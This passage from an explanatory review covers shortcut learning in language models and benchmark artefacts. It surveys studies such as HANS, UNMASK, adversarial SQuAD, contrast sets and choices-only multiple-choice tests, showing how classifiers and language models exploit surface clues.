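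For each benchmark, Pacchiardi and colleagues trained logistic regression, a simple classifier that predicts from a weighted sum of features. The features were either counts of words and pairs of neighbouring words, or measures of readability and vocabulary. They came from the whole prompt, unlike in a partial-input test, but they didn't capture how the sentences fit together, so the classifier's predictions couldn't depend on the argument.

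The benchmarks have between two and seven possible answers, so raw accuracies aren't comparable. Pacchiardi and colleagues used Cohen's kappa instead:

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

Here $P_o$ is the classifier's accuracy and $P_e$ is the accuracy expected by chance. A kappa of 0 means the classifier does no better than chance, and 1 means it is always right. With two equally common answers, a kappa of 0.2 corresponds to 60% accuracy and 0.6 to 80%.

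The best classifier scored above 0.2 on 9 of the 19 benchmarks and above 0.6 on a few of them, including SpaceNLI, which tests spatial inference, and a test about corporate lobbying. Language models scored about as well on these benchmarks as on the others, so these benchmarks weren't simply easier.

It is much less clear whether language models use the clues. On the nine benchmarks with a kappa above 0.2, Pacchiardi and colleagues compared how 44 language models from 11 developers did on the test items the simple classifier had got right and on those it had got wrong. Models from several developers did somewhat better on the items the classifier had got right, but no developer's result reached the usual 0.05 threshold after correction for testing 11 developers. The lowest p-value was 0.059, for both Meta and OpenAI.

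Even a lower p-value wouldn't have shown that the models rely on these features, because the items the classifier got right may simply be easier, as with SNLI's Easy and Hard groups. The 18 OpenAI models were also tested on many of the same items, so their results aren't independent. Pacchiardi and colleagues call their findings inconclusive and say that establishing reliance would require carefully changing the items. Their null results for other developers are also weak, since many were represented by only two models and five benchmarks.

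### UNMASK

UNMASK, which Ravuru and Srivastava published in August 2026, combines the search for clues with that kind of experiment. A language model first reads small batches of training items without their labels and suggests surface patterns. It writes each pattern as a line of code that returns true or false for any item, such as a check for whether the hypothesis is more than 1.5 times as long as the premise. Because the rules are code, a computer can apply them to a whole dataset the same way each time.

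The language model proposed 625 patterns for a sample of 5,000 MultiNLI items. Removing duplicates left 395. A second language model checked whether each rule matched its description, and the first rewrote the faulty ones, which left 301 that worked. Merging rules that picked out mostly the same items reduced these to 172.

UNMASK then uses one part of the sample to test whether each rule is linked to a label, and repeats the test on the rest. It discards rules whose link doesn't recur, groups the remaining rules that tend to match the same items, and ranks the best rule from each group. Ravuru and Srivastava kept the top ten.

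The next step is a quick check on the trained classifier. UNMASK takes items that contain the pattern but have a different label from the one it suggests, and tests whether the classifier wrongly chooses the suggested label unusually often. Both BERT and RoBERTa did so for all ten patterns. These errors could still have another cause, so the last step changes the items.

GPT-4o rewrites an item so that the rule no longer matches but the relation between the sentences stays the same. The rule itself confirms that the pattern has gone, and a model from another developer, Qwen3-32B, judges whether the relation has survived. If either check fails, GPT-4o tries again with feedback. For each accepted edit, UNMASK computes

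$$\Delta p = p(y_k \mid x^{\text{edited}}) - p(y_k \mid x^{\text{original}})$$

where $y_k$ is the label that the pattern suggests. A pattern counts as a shortcut the classifier uses if its removal lowers this probability by more than 3 percentage points on average and the drop is statistically significant.

By this standard, BERT used nine of the ten patterns and RoBERTa used six. The table shows six of the ten patterns. The odds ratio is the odds of the label when the rule matches divided by the odds when it doesn't, so 1 means no link between the rule and the label.

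| Pattern | Suggested label | Odds ratio | Average drop for BERT (points) | Verified on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The sentences share more than two words | Entailment | 3.49 | 15.0 | Both |
| The hypothesis is over 1.5 times as long as the premise | Neutral | 3.26 | 11.1 | Both |
| The hypothesis contains a negation | Contradiction | 2.86 | 7.9 | Both |
| "There", "was", "is" or "are" in the premise, "no" or "none" in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 5.39 | 6.8 | BERT |
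| Words like "all" or "never" in both sentences, but negative ones in only one | Contradiction | 8.05 | 10.1 | BERT |
| "Always", "all" or "every" in the premise, "never", "none" or "no" in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 10.01 | 7.4 | Neither |

The strength of a pattern in the data is evidently a poor predictor of how much a model uses it. The pattern with the largest effect on BERT has one of the lower odds ratios, and three patterns that BERT used barely affected RoBERTa, although both models were trained on MultiNLI.

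Ravuru and Srivastava take the last row as further evidence that a strong correlation needn't be a shortcut. This evidence is less convincing, because removing the pattern lowered the probability by 7.4 points, more than for some patterns that passed. The rule matches only about 1% of contradictions, which would be around 17 in a sample of 5,000 items, so the test may have had too few examples to establish the effect.

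The edits also change more than the pattern. GPT-4o may have to rephrase most of the hypothesis so that it shares no more than two words with the premise, and BERT could become less certain because the new wording is harder. When several patterns occur in the same example, UNMASK removes them together, so Ravuru and Srivastava treat each drop as an upper limit on that pattern's own effect. They checked 100 accepted edits by hand and found that six had changed the correct label. A classifier should change its answer in those six cases, which could add a few points to an average drop.

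Ravuru and Srivastava compared UNMASK's patterns with PMI's on CivilComments, a collection of online comments labelled as toxic or not. The ten words with the highest PMI were all insults. Six of UNMASK's ten rules contained names of demographic groups, and together covered six of the eight groups the dataset's makers marked. This difference matters because a classifier that treats the mere mention of a group as a sign of toxicity will flag harmless comments about it.

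UNMASK also listed insults such as "idiot" and "stupid" as a shortcut on CivilComments, and removing them had the largest effect of all, lowering BERT's probability of "toxic" by 66.8 points. But insults are a large part of what makes a comment toxic, so the drop doesn't show that BERT shouldn't respond to them. Ravuru and Srivastava excuse sentiment words in film reviews for a similar reason.

Rules written as code can capture patterns that word counts miss, such as length and formatting. In one part of RewardBench2, a set of human preferences between chatbot answers, nine of the ten strongest patterns weren't about particular words. In another part, none of the 95 candidate patterns passed the statistical tests. That part may have no surface clues, or it may have clues that a line of code can't express, such as a writer's style or a preference for certain topics.

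## Whether models rely on the shortcuts, and why

A model that works out what two sentences mean and one that only checks how many words they share will give the same answer on most NLI items, so an ordinary test can hardly distinguish them. Researchers therefore build challenge sets of items on which a suspected shortcut gives the wrong answer. UNMASK instead removes the shortcut's clue from an item to see whether the model's answer changes.

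A low score on a test set where the shortcut gives the wrong answer isn't enough to show that a model uses the shortcut, because the items might be hard for other reasons. The evidence is much stronger if the model makes the errors the shortcut predicts and does well on similar items where the shortcut gives the right answer.

### HANS

The best-known challenge set for NLI is HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems), which McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen introduced in *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2019). It targets three rules that a model could learn from MultiNLI.

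| Rule | What the model assumes | Example where the rule fails | MultiNLI training pairs that support it | Pairs that contradict it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | A premise entails any hypothesis built from its words | "The doctor was paid by the actor" → "The doctor paid the actor" | 2,158 | 261 |
| Subsequence | A premise entails any unbroken run of its words | "The doctor near the actor danced" → "The actor danced" | 1,274 | 72 |
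| Constituent | A premise entails any complete grammatical unit inside it | "If the artist slept, the actor ran" → "The artist slept" | 1,004 | 58 |

Each rule is a special case of the one above it, so the counts for each rule include those for the rules below it. On MultiNLI, the lexical overlap rule gives the right answer for 89% of the pairs it covers. The 261 pairs that contradict the rule may not do much to discourage a model from using it. In 133 of them, the premise has a negation that the hypothesis lacks, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A model could learn a second shortcut for those pairs and keep using the overlap rule for the rest.

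A program generated the HANS items from 30 templates, 1,000 per template. Each rule has five templates on which it gives the right answer and five on which it doesn't. One of the subsequence templates is "The [noun] [preposition] the [second noun] [verb]", with the hypothesis "The [second noun] [verb]".

McCoy and colleagues chose words that make every sentence plausible, because a model could reject an implausible hypothesis, such as "The book read the student", without looking at the premise. They also used only verbs that appear at least 50 times in MultiNLI's training set in each grammatical pattern the templates need. They counted both neutral and contradiction as "non-entailment", so a model that always answers "entailment" scores 50% on HANS.

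They fine-tuned BERT on MultiNLI, where it got 84% of the ordinary test items right, and then ran it on HANS.

| Correct answer | Lexical overlap items | Subsequence items | Constituent items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | 95% | 99% | 98% |
| Non-entailment | 16% | 4% | 16% |

BERT answered "entailment" almost every time. Three older models did the same, and none of them got more than 11% right in any non-entailment group.

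BERT didn't always follow the rules, though. It got 39% of examples right when the premise joined two nouns with "and", and about half right when the hypothesis repeated a clause that followed a word such as "if" or "unless". It got none right when the hypothesis swapped the premise's subject and object, as when "The judge called the lawyer" became "The lawyer called the judge".

HANS is also hard for people. Crowd workers got 76% of a sample right, and three linguists got 97%. In another study, crowd workers got 92% right on MultiNLI. But the crowd workers on HANS did about equally well on entailed items (75%) and non-entailed ones (77%), so the difficulty of the sentences doesn't by itself produce errors as one-sided as BERT's.

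### Unfamiliar sentences

A common objection to challenge sets is that they test strange sentences instead of the shortcut. "The senators paid in the office danced" is grammatical, but people hardly ever write like that. Joshi and colleagues found that RoBERTa did much better on MultiNLI's exceptions to the overlap rule than on those in HANS, which gives the objection some support.

The pattern of BERT's errors rules out the simplest version of this objection. BERT got 100% of the entailed passives right and 0% of the non-entailed ones, although both kinds have premises like "The senators were helped by the managers". If the grammar had merely confused BERT, it should have made mistakes on both.

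But BERT may compare familiar sentences fairly well and fall back on word overlap when the grammar is unusual. In that case, the shortcut found with HANS would be real, but BERT would use it less often on ordinary text than its HANS score suggests. This is also the most plausible explanation for RoBERTa's results, though its two scores come from different items and can't show whether it is correct.

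McCoy and colleagues also tested whether BERT could learn to handle these sentences. They added 30,000 items built from the HANS templates to MultiNLI, making it about 8% larger, and retrained BERT. It then got essentially everything in HANS right, so it could learn the distinctions once the training data required them.

To check whether BERT had only memorised the templates, they repeated the training with some templates left out. Accuracy on non-entailed sentences with adverbs such as "probably" still rose from 8% to 84%, although BERT had seen no such sentences in the added data. On entailed passives, however, accuracy fell from 100% to 0%. The added data still contained non-entailed passives, and BERT had apparently learned a new shortcut from them, that a passive premise means "non-entailment".

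### Distractor sentences

An earlier challenge set added one sentence to SQuAD paragraphs and left the original text unchanged. SQuAD asks questions about Wikipedia paragraphs, and every answer is a phrase from the paragraph. A model could use a shortcut by finding the sentence that shares the most words with the question and picking a phrase of the right type from it.

Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, wrote sentences to mislead reading comprehension models that rely on shortcuts. For the question "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?", their program changed "ABC" to "NBC" and "domestic" to "foreign", chose "Central Park" as a fake answer, and produced "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution." Crowd workers corrected the grammar, and others removed any sentence that conflicted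 with the real answer. Jia and Liang then added a remaining sentence to the end of the paragraph the question was about.

The average F1 score of 16 published models fell from 75.4 to 36.4 on a harsh version of the test, which tries up to five added sentences on each model and keeps the one that produces the worst answer. When the added sentence was chosen at random, the models still averaged only about 47, while people's score fell from 92.6 to 89.2.

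The errors were also consistent with word matching. The four models that Jia and Liang studied most closely took 96.6% of their wrong answers from the added sentence. They were less likely to be misled when the question repeated a phrase from the original paragraph, which would have made the sentence containing the correct answer a better match.

Ordinary SQuAD paragraphs don't end with an irrelevant sentence, so models may have scored lower partly because the format was unfamiliar. Jia and Liang retrained one model on paragraphs with added sentences, and its score on the test rose from 34.8 to 70.4. When they moved the added sentence to the start of the paragraph and used different fake answers, the retrained model scored 39.2, hardly better than the 34.3 it had scored before retraining. It had probably learned to ignore the last sentence and to reject the usual fake answers. A good score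 on a challenge set is therefore weak evidence that a model has stopped relying on a shortcut if the model was trained on similar items.

### Arguments with balanced cues

The clearest case of a score that depended on artefacts comes from a test of argument reasoning. *The Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task* (2017) introduced a dataset of about 2,000 arguments from comments on news articles. Each item has a claim, a reason for it, and two possible warrants, which are unstated assumptions that would connect the reason to a conclusion. The model must choose the warrant that supports the claim.

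In one item, the claim is that Google is not a harmful monopoly, and the reason is that people can choose not to use it. The right warrant is "Other search engines don't redirect to Google", while the wrong one, "All other search engines redirect to Google", would support the opposite claim.

In *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, Niven and Kao (2019) report that BERT's best run got 77% right on an argument comprehension task, only three points below people with no training in the task. They found this suspicious because the items require knowledge about the world and BERT had only 1,210 training examples.

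They measured each cue word's coverage, which is the share of items in which exactly one of the two warrants contains the word, and its productivity, which is how often that warrant is the right one. "Not" had a coverage of 64% and a productivity of 61% across the dataset. On the test items its productivity was only 52%, so BERT must have used other cues too. Given only the warrants, with no claim or reason, BERT still reached 71% accuracy in its best run.

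Niven and Kao then made a copy of each item with the claim negated. For the claim that Google *is* a harmful monopoly, the other warrant becomes the right one. In the combined test set, each warrant is right once and wrong once, so a model that looks only at the warrants must score 50%. BERT averaged 50%, and its best run reached 53%.

They conclude that cues account for all of BERT's original score. The balanced test supports this much better than their other argument, which adds up small differences between scores that are each the best of 20 runs. BERT's median score fell when they gave it the reason or the claim as well as the warrants.

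Unfamiliar language is also an unlikely explanation, since the new items reuse the old warrants and reasons and change only the claim. But Niven and Kao's statement that BERT "has learned nothing about argument comprehension" applies to a model trained on this small dataset and doesn't establish what BERT could learn from better data.

### Contrast sets

Negating the claim works because of how that dataset is built. In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) proposed a method for almost any benchmark. Experts, preferably the dataset's creators, make small changes to test items that usually reverse the answer. Each original item and its edited versions form a contrast set.

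In one reading comprehension item, a passage describes a man as "a dissolute alcoholic", and the model has to predict whether he drinks every other night. An edited version says he has very healthy habits, which makes this unlikely. Most of the wording is unchanged, so any artefacts in it remain and now suggest the wrong answer.

The team made contrast sets for ten datasets, six of which appear in the table. "Consistency" is the percentage of contrast sets in which the model got every item right, including the original. The measures of accuracy differ between datasets, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful.

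| Dataset | Model, original items | Model, edited items | Consistency | People, original and edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb (film reviews) | 93.8 | 84.2 | 77.8 | 94.3 and 93.9 |
| PERSPECTRUM (for or against a claim) | 90.3 | 85.7 | 78.8 | 91.5 and 90.3 |
| Quoref | 70.5 | 55.4 | 29.9 | 95.2 and 88.4 |
| ROPES | 47.7 | 32.5 | 17.6 | 76.0 and 73.0 |
| DROP | 79.9 | 54.2 | 39.0 | Not tested |
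| Grammar (what a phrase belongs to) | 64.7 | 46.0 | 17.3 | Not tested |

The researchers tested people on four of the datasets, and in three of them people did nearly as well on the edited items as on the originals. In the fourth, Quoref, people's scores fell by 6.8 points and the model's by 15.1, so the edits probably made the questions somewhat harder as well as removing the help from artefacts.

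The DROP editors added reasoning steps to some questions, which could explain part of the 25.7-point fall. But the model did better on those questions (67.5 F1) than on questions where the editors had changed the order of events (47.3). DROP's questions about order usually follow the order of the passage, so the lower score looks more like the result of a shortcut.

The low consistency scores are less striking given that a model must get both the original and the edited item right. On IMDb, the model classified 93.8% of original reviews and 84.2% of edited reviews correctly. If these successes were independent, it would get both right about 79% of the time (0.938 × 0.842), and it actually did so 77.8% of the time.

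On the grammar task, the same calculation gives about 30%, but the model scored only 17.3%. A model that often gives the same answer to both versions would be expected to score this low, since it then gets one right and the other wrong. In "They demanded talks with local US commanders", the last phrase belongs to "talks", but in "They demanded talks with great urgency", it belongs to "demanded". Gardner and colleagues think the model mostly relied on the words "demanded talks with" and ignored what followed.

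They also point out that contrast sets have only "negative predictive power". A failure shows that a model's rule differs from the correct one near that item, but a model that passes may still have the wrong rule, because the editors can write only a few of the possible variations.

### Planted shortcuts

Researchers can mostly avoid the problem of unfamiliar sentences by planting a shortcut themselves. Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Shortcut Maze*, added the word "honestly" to restaurant and business reviews from Yelp. They added it to none of the one-star reviews, a quarter of the two-star reviews, and so on up to all of the five-star reviews. After fine-tuning BERT on these reviews, they tested it on one set with the same pattern and another with the pattern reversed.

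Both test sets contain similar sentences, so a large difference between the scores must come from the planted word. BERT's accuracy was 63.4% with the pattern and 36.4% when the pattern was reversed. On a dataset with four emotion labels, its accuracy fell from 91.4% to 20.3%, which is worse than choosing a label at random.

BERT also picked up subtler patterns. A language model rewrote the emotion texts in the style of Shakespeare or Hemingway, with the style depending on the label. Reversing that pattern cut BERT's accuracy from 73.7% to 18.7%. In beer reviews, BERT could use praise for the smell to predict praise for how the beer felt in the mouth. Breaking that link lowered accuracy from 91.2% to 69.5%.

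These experiments show that BERT will use a shortcut, but the planted patterns are stronger than most natural artefacts. The results are therefore a poor guide to how much BERT's score on an ordinary benchmark depends on shortcuts. Zhou and colleagues also tested Llama models with 7 to 13 billion parameters and found that larger models weren't reliably more robust.

### Why training finds shortcuts

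During fine-tuning, a rule that works for 89% of the relevant items removes most of a model's error on them, and the few exceptions provide little training signal for learning a better one.

This doesn't fully explain BERT's results on HANS, because BERT's internal representations already contained much of the information the task required. Other researchers had recovered who did what to whom from them with over 90% accuracy. BERT could in principle have used this information to tell "The judge called the lawyer" from "The lawyer called the judge", yet it relied on word overlap.

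A feature's predictivity is how often it matches the label, and its availability is how easily a model can extract and use it. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) uses both terms and notes that researchers disagree about what makes a feature simple. Some judge simplicity by how few parameters a model needs to learn the feature, others by how easily a simple classifier can read the feature from a network before training.

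Networks sometimes rely on the feature that is easier to extract even when it is less predictive. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) describes earlier experiments on images in which networks relied on a feature with a simple, linear relationship to the label and neglected a more predictive feature whose relationship to the label was complicated.

### Extractability and counterexamples

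Lovering, Jha and colleagues tested this idea on language in *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models* (2021). Their experiments have a target feature $t$, which always gives the right answer, and a spurious feature $s$, which usually accompanies it. Two quantities should determine which feature the model uses.

The first is how many training items contradict the shortcut because they contain $s$ without $t$:

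$$\text{s-only rate} = \frac{|D_{\text{s-only}}|}{|D|}$$

Here $D$ is the set of training items. The second is how easily the model can extract each feature, which they measure by minimum description length (MDL). They train a classifier to detect the feature and calculate how many bits it would take to transmit the correct labels to someone using that classifier as it learns. If the classifier learns quickly, it soon predicts most labels and few bits are needed. The relative extractability of the target is

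$$\frac{\text{MDL}(s)}{\text{MDL}(t)}$$

A value above 1 means that the target feature is easier to extract than the spurious one.

They first trained a small neural network on lists of ten numbers, where the spurious feature was the presence of a 2. When the target was the presence of a 1, the two features were about equally easy to extract, and the network learned to ignore the 2 even when only 0.1% of the training items contradicted the shortcut. When the target was whether the first and last numbers matched, it was much harder to extract than the 2 (relative extractability of about 0.001), and the network kept making errors even when a large share of the training items did contradict the shortcut.

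Lovering and colleagues then fine-tuned language models to recognise grammatical sentences. In one task, "No student who was wrong ever resigned" is acceptable, but "The student who was not wrong ever resigned" isn't, because "not" is in the wrong place to allow "ever". The target feature is a negation in a position that allows "ever", and the spurious feature is a negative word anywhere in the sentence.

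Across 20 such tasks, models needed fewer counterexamples when the target feature was easier to extract relative to the shortcut. The rank correlation between this relative extractability and the share of counterexamples needed was −0.82 for BERT, −0.67 for T5 and −0.50 for GPT-2. When the target was easier to extract than the shortcut, models could learn the target without any counterexamples.

This helps explain how BERT can represent the structure of a sentence and still answer by word overlap. A model may represent a feature but never learn to rely on it in ordinary training, because a surface clue is much easier to use. Lovering and colleagues acknowledge that they have shown a correlation, not that extractability causes a model's choice of feature. They suggest testing for causation by first training a model in a way that makes the target feature easier to extract.

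The preference also seems to occur when a model learns from rewards for its outputs instead of labelled examples. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) applied the same measure to GPT-2 models and found a similar bias.

### Minority examples

If counterexamples matter this much, a few of them might explain why newer models do better on HANS. *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models* (Tu, Lalwani and colleagues, 2020) compared models with different amounts of pretraining, the general training on text before fine-tuning.

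| Model | MultiNLI | HANS |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-base without pretraining | 67.9% | 49.9% |
| BERT-base | 84.5% | 62.5% |
| BERT-large | 86.2% | 71.4% |
| RoBERTa-base | 87.4% | 74.1% |
| RoBERTa-large | 89.1% | 77.1% |

Tu and colleagues attribute RoBERTa's ability to handle sentences unlike most of those in MultiNLI to a few exceptions in the training data, rather than simply to its having learned more English from about ten times as much text as BERT. MultiNLI's 393,000 training items include 727 non-entailed pairs in which every word of the hypothesis appears in the premise, which Tu and colleagues call minority examples. (McCoy and colleagues counted 261, presumably by a stricter definition.)

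They ranked the non-entailed pairs by word overlap and removed those with the most. Accuracy on HANS fell sharply, and most pretrained models scored close to chance after 6.4% of the training data had been removed. Removing the same number of random pairs did not cause a similar drop. The 6.4% amounts to about 25,000 pairs, far more than the 727 with full overlap, so pairs with only partial overlap must also have helped the models.

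The models evidently learned from these examples when the overlap rule fails. Pretraining made them better at generalising from a few exceptions, but they still needed some to learn from.

Models also learn the exceptions late. BERT's accuracy on ordinary MultiNLI items levelled off after about three passes through the training data, while its HANS accuracy kept rising until about the tenth. Longer training is why Tu and colleagues got 62.5% on HANS from BERT-base when McCoy and colleagues had got only about 54%. A developer who stops training when the ordinary score stops improving would miss most of that gain.

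Pretraining doesn't help with every shortcut. In Quora Question Pairs, a model decides whether two questions mean the same thing, and questions that contain the same words usually do. A challenge set called PAWS includes exceptions, such as "Are all dogs smart or can some be dumb?" and "Are all dogs dumb or can some be smart?" Pretrained models got only 36% to 43% of these exceptions right, about the same as a BERT model with no pretraining (41%).

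The training data did include 247 exceptions of this kind, but they may have been too few for such difficult sentences. When Tu and colleagues trained models on about 12,000 items from each challenge set, the models quickly reached 100% on HANS but struggled to reach 90% on PAWS. The PAWS sentences average 20.7 words, compared with 9.2 for HANS. Models thus need more counterexamples when the distinction is harder to learn.

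### Memory and word frequency in prompted models

A prompted model has had less opportunity to learn a benchmark's artefacts, but it can still rely on shortcuts learned in its general training. *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks* (McKenna et al., 2023) describes two that affect inference.

Attestation bias is a model's tendency to judge entailment by whether it has memorised the hypothesis as true. Suppose the premise is "Napoleon visited Corsica" and the hypothesis is "Napoleon was born in Corsica". The hypothesis is true but doesn't follow from the premise, so a model that relies on the memorised fact may wrongly answer "entailment".

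Attestation bias can look the same as the hypothesis-only shortcut in SNLI, since in both cases the model judges the hypothesis without properly using the premise. *Explicit Inductive Inference using Large Language Models* (2024) explains that attestation bias comes from pretraining, whereas the hypothesis-only effect comes from artefacts in the labelled data. Removing every word that gives away the label from a dataset would therefore leave attestation bias in place. McKenna and colleagues suspect that remembered facts may also have helped some of the older hypothesis-only classifiers.

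The second is relative frequency bias. General words tend to be more common than specific ones, and a specific statement often entails a more general one. If somebody sprints, they also run. A model could therefore answer "entailment" whenever the hypothesis uses a more common word than the premise, without comparing their meanings. McKenna and colleagues report that memory and word frequency both greatly changed the behaviour of three major families of language models.

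### Clues in the prompt's examples

The solved examples in a prompt can create another kind of shortcut. Suppose every positive film review in the prompt is long and every negative one is short. The examples then fit two rules, one about opinion and one about length, and the model may not follow the one the user intended. Researchers can test which rule it follows by giving it a short positive review.

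*Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations* (2023) used ambiguous examples and found that pretraining gives models a strong bias towards inferring some tasks over others, and that adding simple explanations to the examples can steer which task they infer. A model already biased towards judging opinion may ignore an accidental pattern in length, but the same bias could lead it to do the wrong task if the benchmark asks for something less familiar.

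Lovering and colleagues' measure of extractability would be a natural way to predict which rule a model will choose, but it isn't straightforward to apply to prompting. They linked extractability to how much contrary evidence a model needs during fine-tuning, and prompting involves no fine-tuning.

### Results from current models

In 2026, Ravuru and Srivastava found that BERT, the kind of model that first showed the overlap shortcut, still used it after fine-tuning on MultiNLI. This isn't surprising, since neither the model nor its training data had changed. Their method for reducing such reliance raised accuracy on HANS by up to 12.6 points. *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?* (2025) used HANS to test whether a fine-tuned Llama 2 model with seven billion parameters relied on the same shortcut.

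These studies don't show how often today's prompted models use the overlap shortcut. Such models can probably detect most swaps of subject and object, but a more capable model could still use the shortcut on a given benchmark. Xu and Gao's agent logs are somewhat encouraging because GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 5 depended much less on the clue in them than the small fine-tuned models did.

Wang and Song (2026) provide better evidence about remembered facts in *When the Text Is Silent*. They tested GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5.5 on short texts that used the names of 995 famous people. The models had to state each person's occupation, age group, country and gender using only the text, or answer that they couldn't determine it. The researchers also ran each text with ordinary names to measure the effect of recognising the celebrity.

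Some texts contradicted what the models had learned, for example by describing somebody with a film star's name as a plumber in Winnipeg. The three models recognised between 93% and 99% of the names, but none ever gave the remembered answer when the text contradicted it. Earlier question-answering systems had sometimes given the remembered answer instead of the one in the text.

The results differed when the text gave no relevant information, as in a sentence about a person joining a community choir. GPT-5.6 Luna supplied the celebrity's occupation 17.0 percentage points more often for the celebrity's name than for an invented one. The increases were 14.9 points for age and 6.8 for country. The other two models didn't show this effect in the standard test.

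This remaining failure closely resembles attestation bias. In NLI terms, a text that doesn't give a person's job is neutral about whether they are an actor, so "actor" is the wrong answer even if it is true of the celebrity. Ordinary fact-checking would miss nearly all of these mistakes, because 98.6% of the unsupported answers were correct about the celebrity.

The instructions affected how often models gave specific answers. When Wang and Song promised a bonus for each specific answer, the rate rose by 12.4 points. When they warned that inaccurate annotators would be removed, it rose by 8.7 points. Telling the models that the person might only share a celebrity's name eliminated the effect, as did replacing the name with a placeholder, but both changes made the models' gender labels less reliable in some cases.

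## Answering multiple-choice questions without the question

Researchers can run a partial-input test on a multiple-choice benchmark by hiding the question and showing the model only the options. The share of questions the model then answers correctly is its choices-only accuracy. With four options, random guessing would get about 25% right.

Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024), in *Artifacts or Abduction*, gave four prompted models, including Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters, only the answer choices from MMLU, HellaSwag and ARC, a set of school science questions. Each prompt included 5 to 25 solved examples, also without their questions. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark, the model clearly beat the baseline of always giving the most common letter. Llama 2 had the largest gain, scoring 58.5% on HellaSwag, 33 points above the baseline. HellaSwag is the only one of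 the three benchmarks with machine-written wrong answers, so differences in style may have given many of them away.

To test whether the models had memorised the benchmarks, the researchers showed them each question with four copies of the right answer, with four blank options, or with no options, and asked for the letter. Only one score was even slightly above the baseline. The models therefore had probably not memorised the letters, but they could still have remembered the wording of the right answers.

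The researchers also had the models judge each option by itself as true or false. If a model called two options true and one of them was right, it scored half a point, as if it had guessed between them. On ARC and MMLU, the models scored lower this way than when they saw all the options together, so they must have gained something from comparing options. On HellaSwag, two models did better with one ending at a time, which suggests that single endings contain strong clues.

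### A classifier trained on the options

In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, a small open model, to pick the right option without the question. If a benchmark had its own training set, they trained on that. Otherwise they trained on a random half of the test set and tested on the other half.

The table adds Cohen's kappa (0 for guessing, 1 for a perfect score), because the benchmarks have different numbers of options.

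| Benchmark | Guessing | Options only | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoldenSwag (a corrected subset of HellaSwag) | 25% | 93% | 0.91 |
| HellaSwag | 25% | 87% | 0.83 |
| TruthfulQA, two-option version | 50% | 83% | 0.66 |
| MMMU-Pro (questions about images) | 10% | 51% | 0.46 |
| MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU) | 10% | 41% | 0.34 |
| SuperGPQA (graduate-level questions) | 10% | 34% | 0.27 |
| MMLU | 25% | 39% | 0.19 |

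MMLU, which takes many of its questions from exams for people, has the weakest clues in the table. GPT-4 Turbo wrote extra distractors for MMLU-Pro, whose kappa is nearly twice as high. The classifier scored 61% on YourBench's imitation of MMLU, in which a language model wrote the questions and all the options. Chandak and colleagues suspect that machine-written options make the problem worse. Proebsting and Poliak's findings on NLI hypotheses written by language models fit this suspicion, although the multiple-choice benchmarks also differ in other ways.

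Some of the clues are easy to see. One MMLU-Pro question asks which components of eukaryotic cells are missing from bacteria. The right option lists six components, while each of the nine distractors lists three. In a chemistry question, nine options end in "J/K" and the right one is just "0". The researchers chose these examples from the items the classifier got right, but they don't know whether it used these clues.

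A less visible clue is how often people write about each option. If the options are Paris, Tallinn and Antananarivo, somebody who hasn't seen the question might choose Paris because it is the most familiar. Zotos, van Rijn and Nissim (2026), in *Corpus Prevalence of Multiple-Choice Question Options*, tested this strategy on two private sets of university exam questions and a public set of science questions. For each item, they retrieved passages related to the options and counted how many were closest in meaning to each one. When the passages came from Wikipedia, always choosing the most prevalent option gave scores up to 9.0% above the guessing baseline. So even exams written by teachers contain some of these clues.

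All these classifier scores come from in-distribution tests. When the researchers split a test set in half, questions from the same exam or document could end up in both halves, so the classifier may have learned some patterns specific to particular sources. Qwen3-4B scored 23% on MMLU-Pro from the answer options alone before fine-tuning and 41% after it.

### Inferring the missing question

A model can also answer correctly without the question by working out what the question probably was. If the options are oil, coal, trees and aluminium, a well-informed person might guess that the question asks for a renewable resource and choose trees. Unlike noticing a missing unit, this takes some knowledge of the subject.

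Balepur and colleagues (2024) asked models to write a question that fitted the options and then answer it. Accuracy on ARC and MMLU was close to ordinary choices-only accuracy. They then read a sample of Llama 2's questions for ARC. In the 43 cases where the model chose the right option and its question was answerable, 42% of the questions meant the same as the original. None of its questions did when it chose a wrong option.

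Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, repeated the test with 12 newer models on 1,000 questions from each of ARC, MMLU and SuperGPQA. They ran every model with and without written reasoning before the answer. All the models scored well above chance when given only the options, and GPT-5 reached 55.7% on ARC.

Reasoning raised choices-only accuracy in 15 of the 36 combinations of model and benchmark. It helped more often when the models could also see the question. Longer reasoning barely improved GPT-5 Mini's choices-only score. The models may therefore use much the same methods whether or not they write out their reasoning.

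To identify those methods, one researcher read 180 explanations for ARC items, 60 each from Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4 and a Qwen3 model. A second researcher independently labelled 20 of them and agreed 93% of the time. They identified five strategies, and an explanation could use more than one.

| Strategy | Example from the models' explanations |
|---|---|
| Recalling facts | The option "need energy to survive" stands out as true of all living things |
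| Eliminating false options | An option is wrong because spiders eat insects, not grass |
| Noticing patterns | Three of the options are non-renewable resources |
| Inferring the question | The question is probably about how to get reliable results |
| Using a shallow cue | 1.5 is the "messiest" number |

Balepur and colleagues consider only the shallow cues clearly problematic, because the other strategies use knowledge or reasoning that the questions are meant to test, or go beyond it. On ARC, explanations with a shallow cue had about half the odds of leading to the right answer as those without one. On MMLU, none of the strategies predicted whether the answer would be right.

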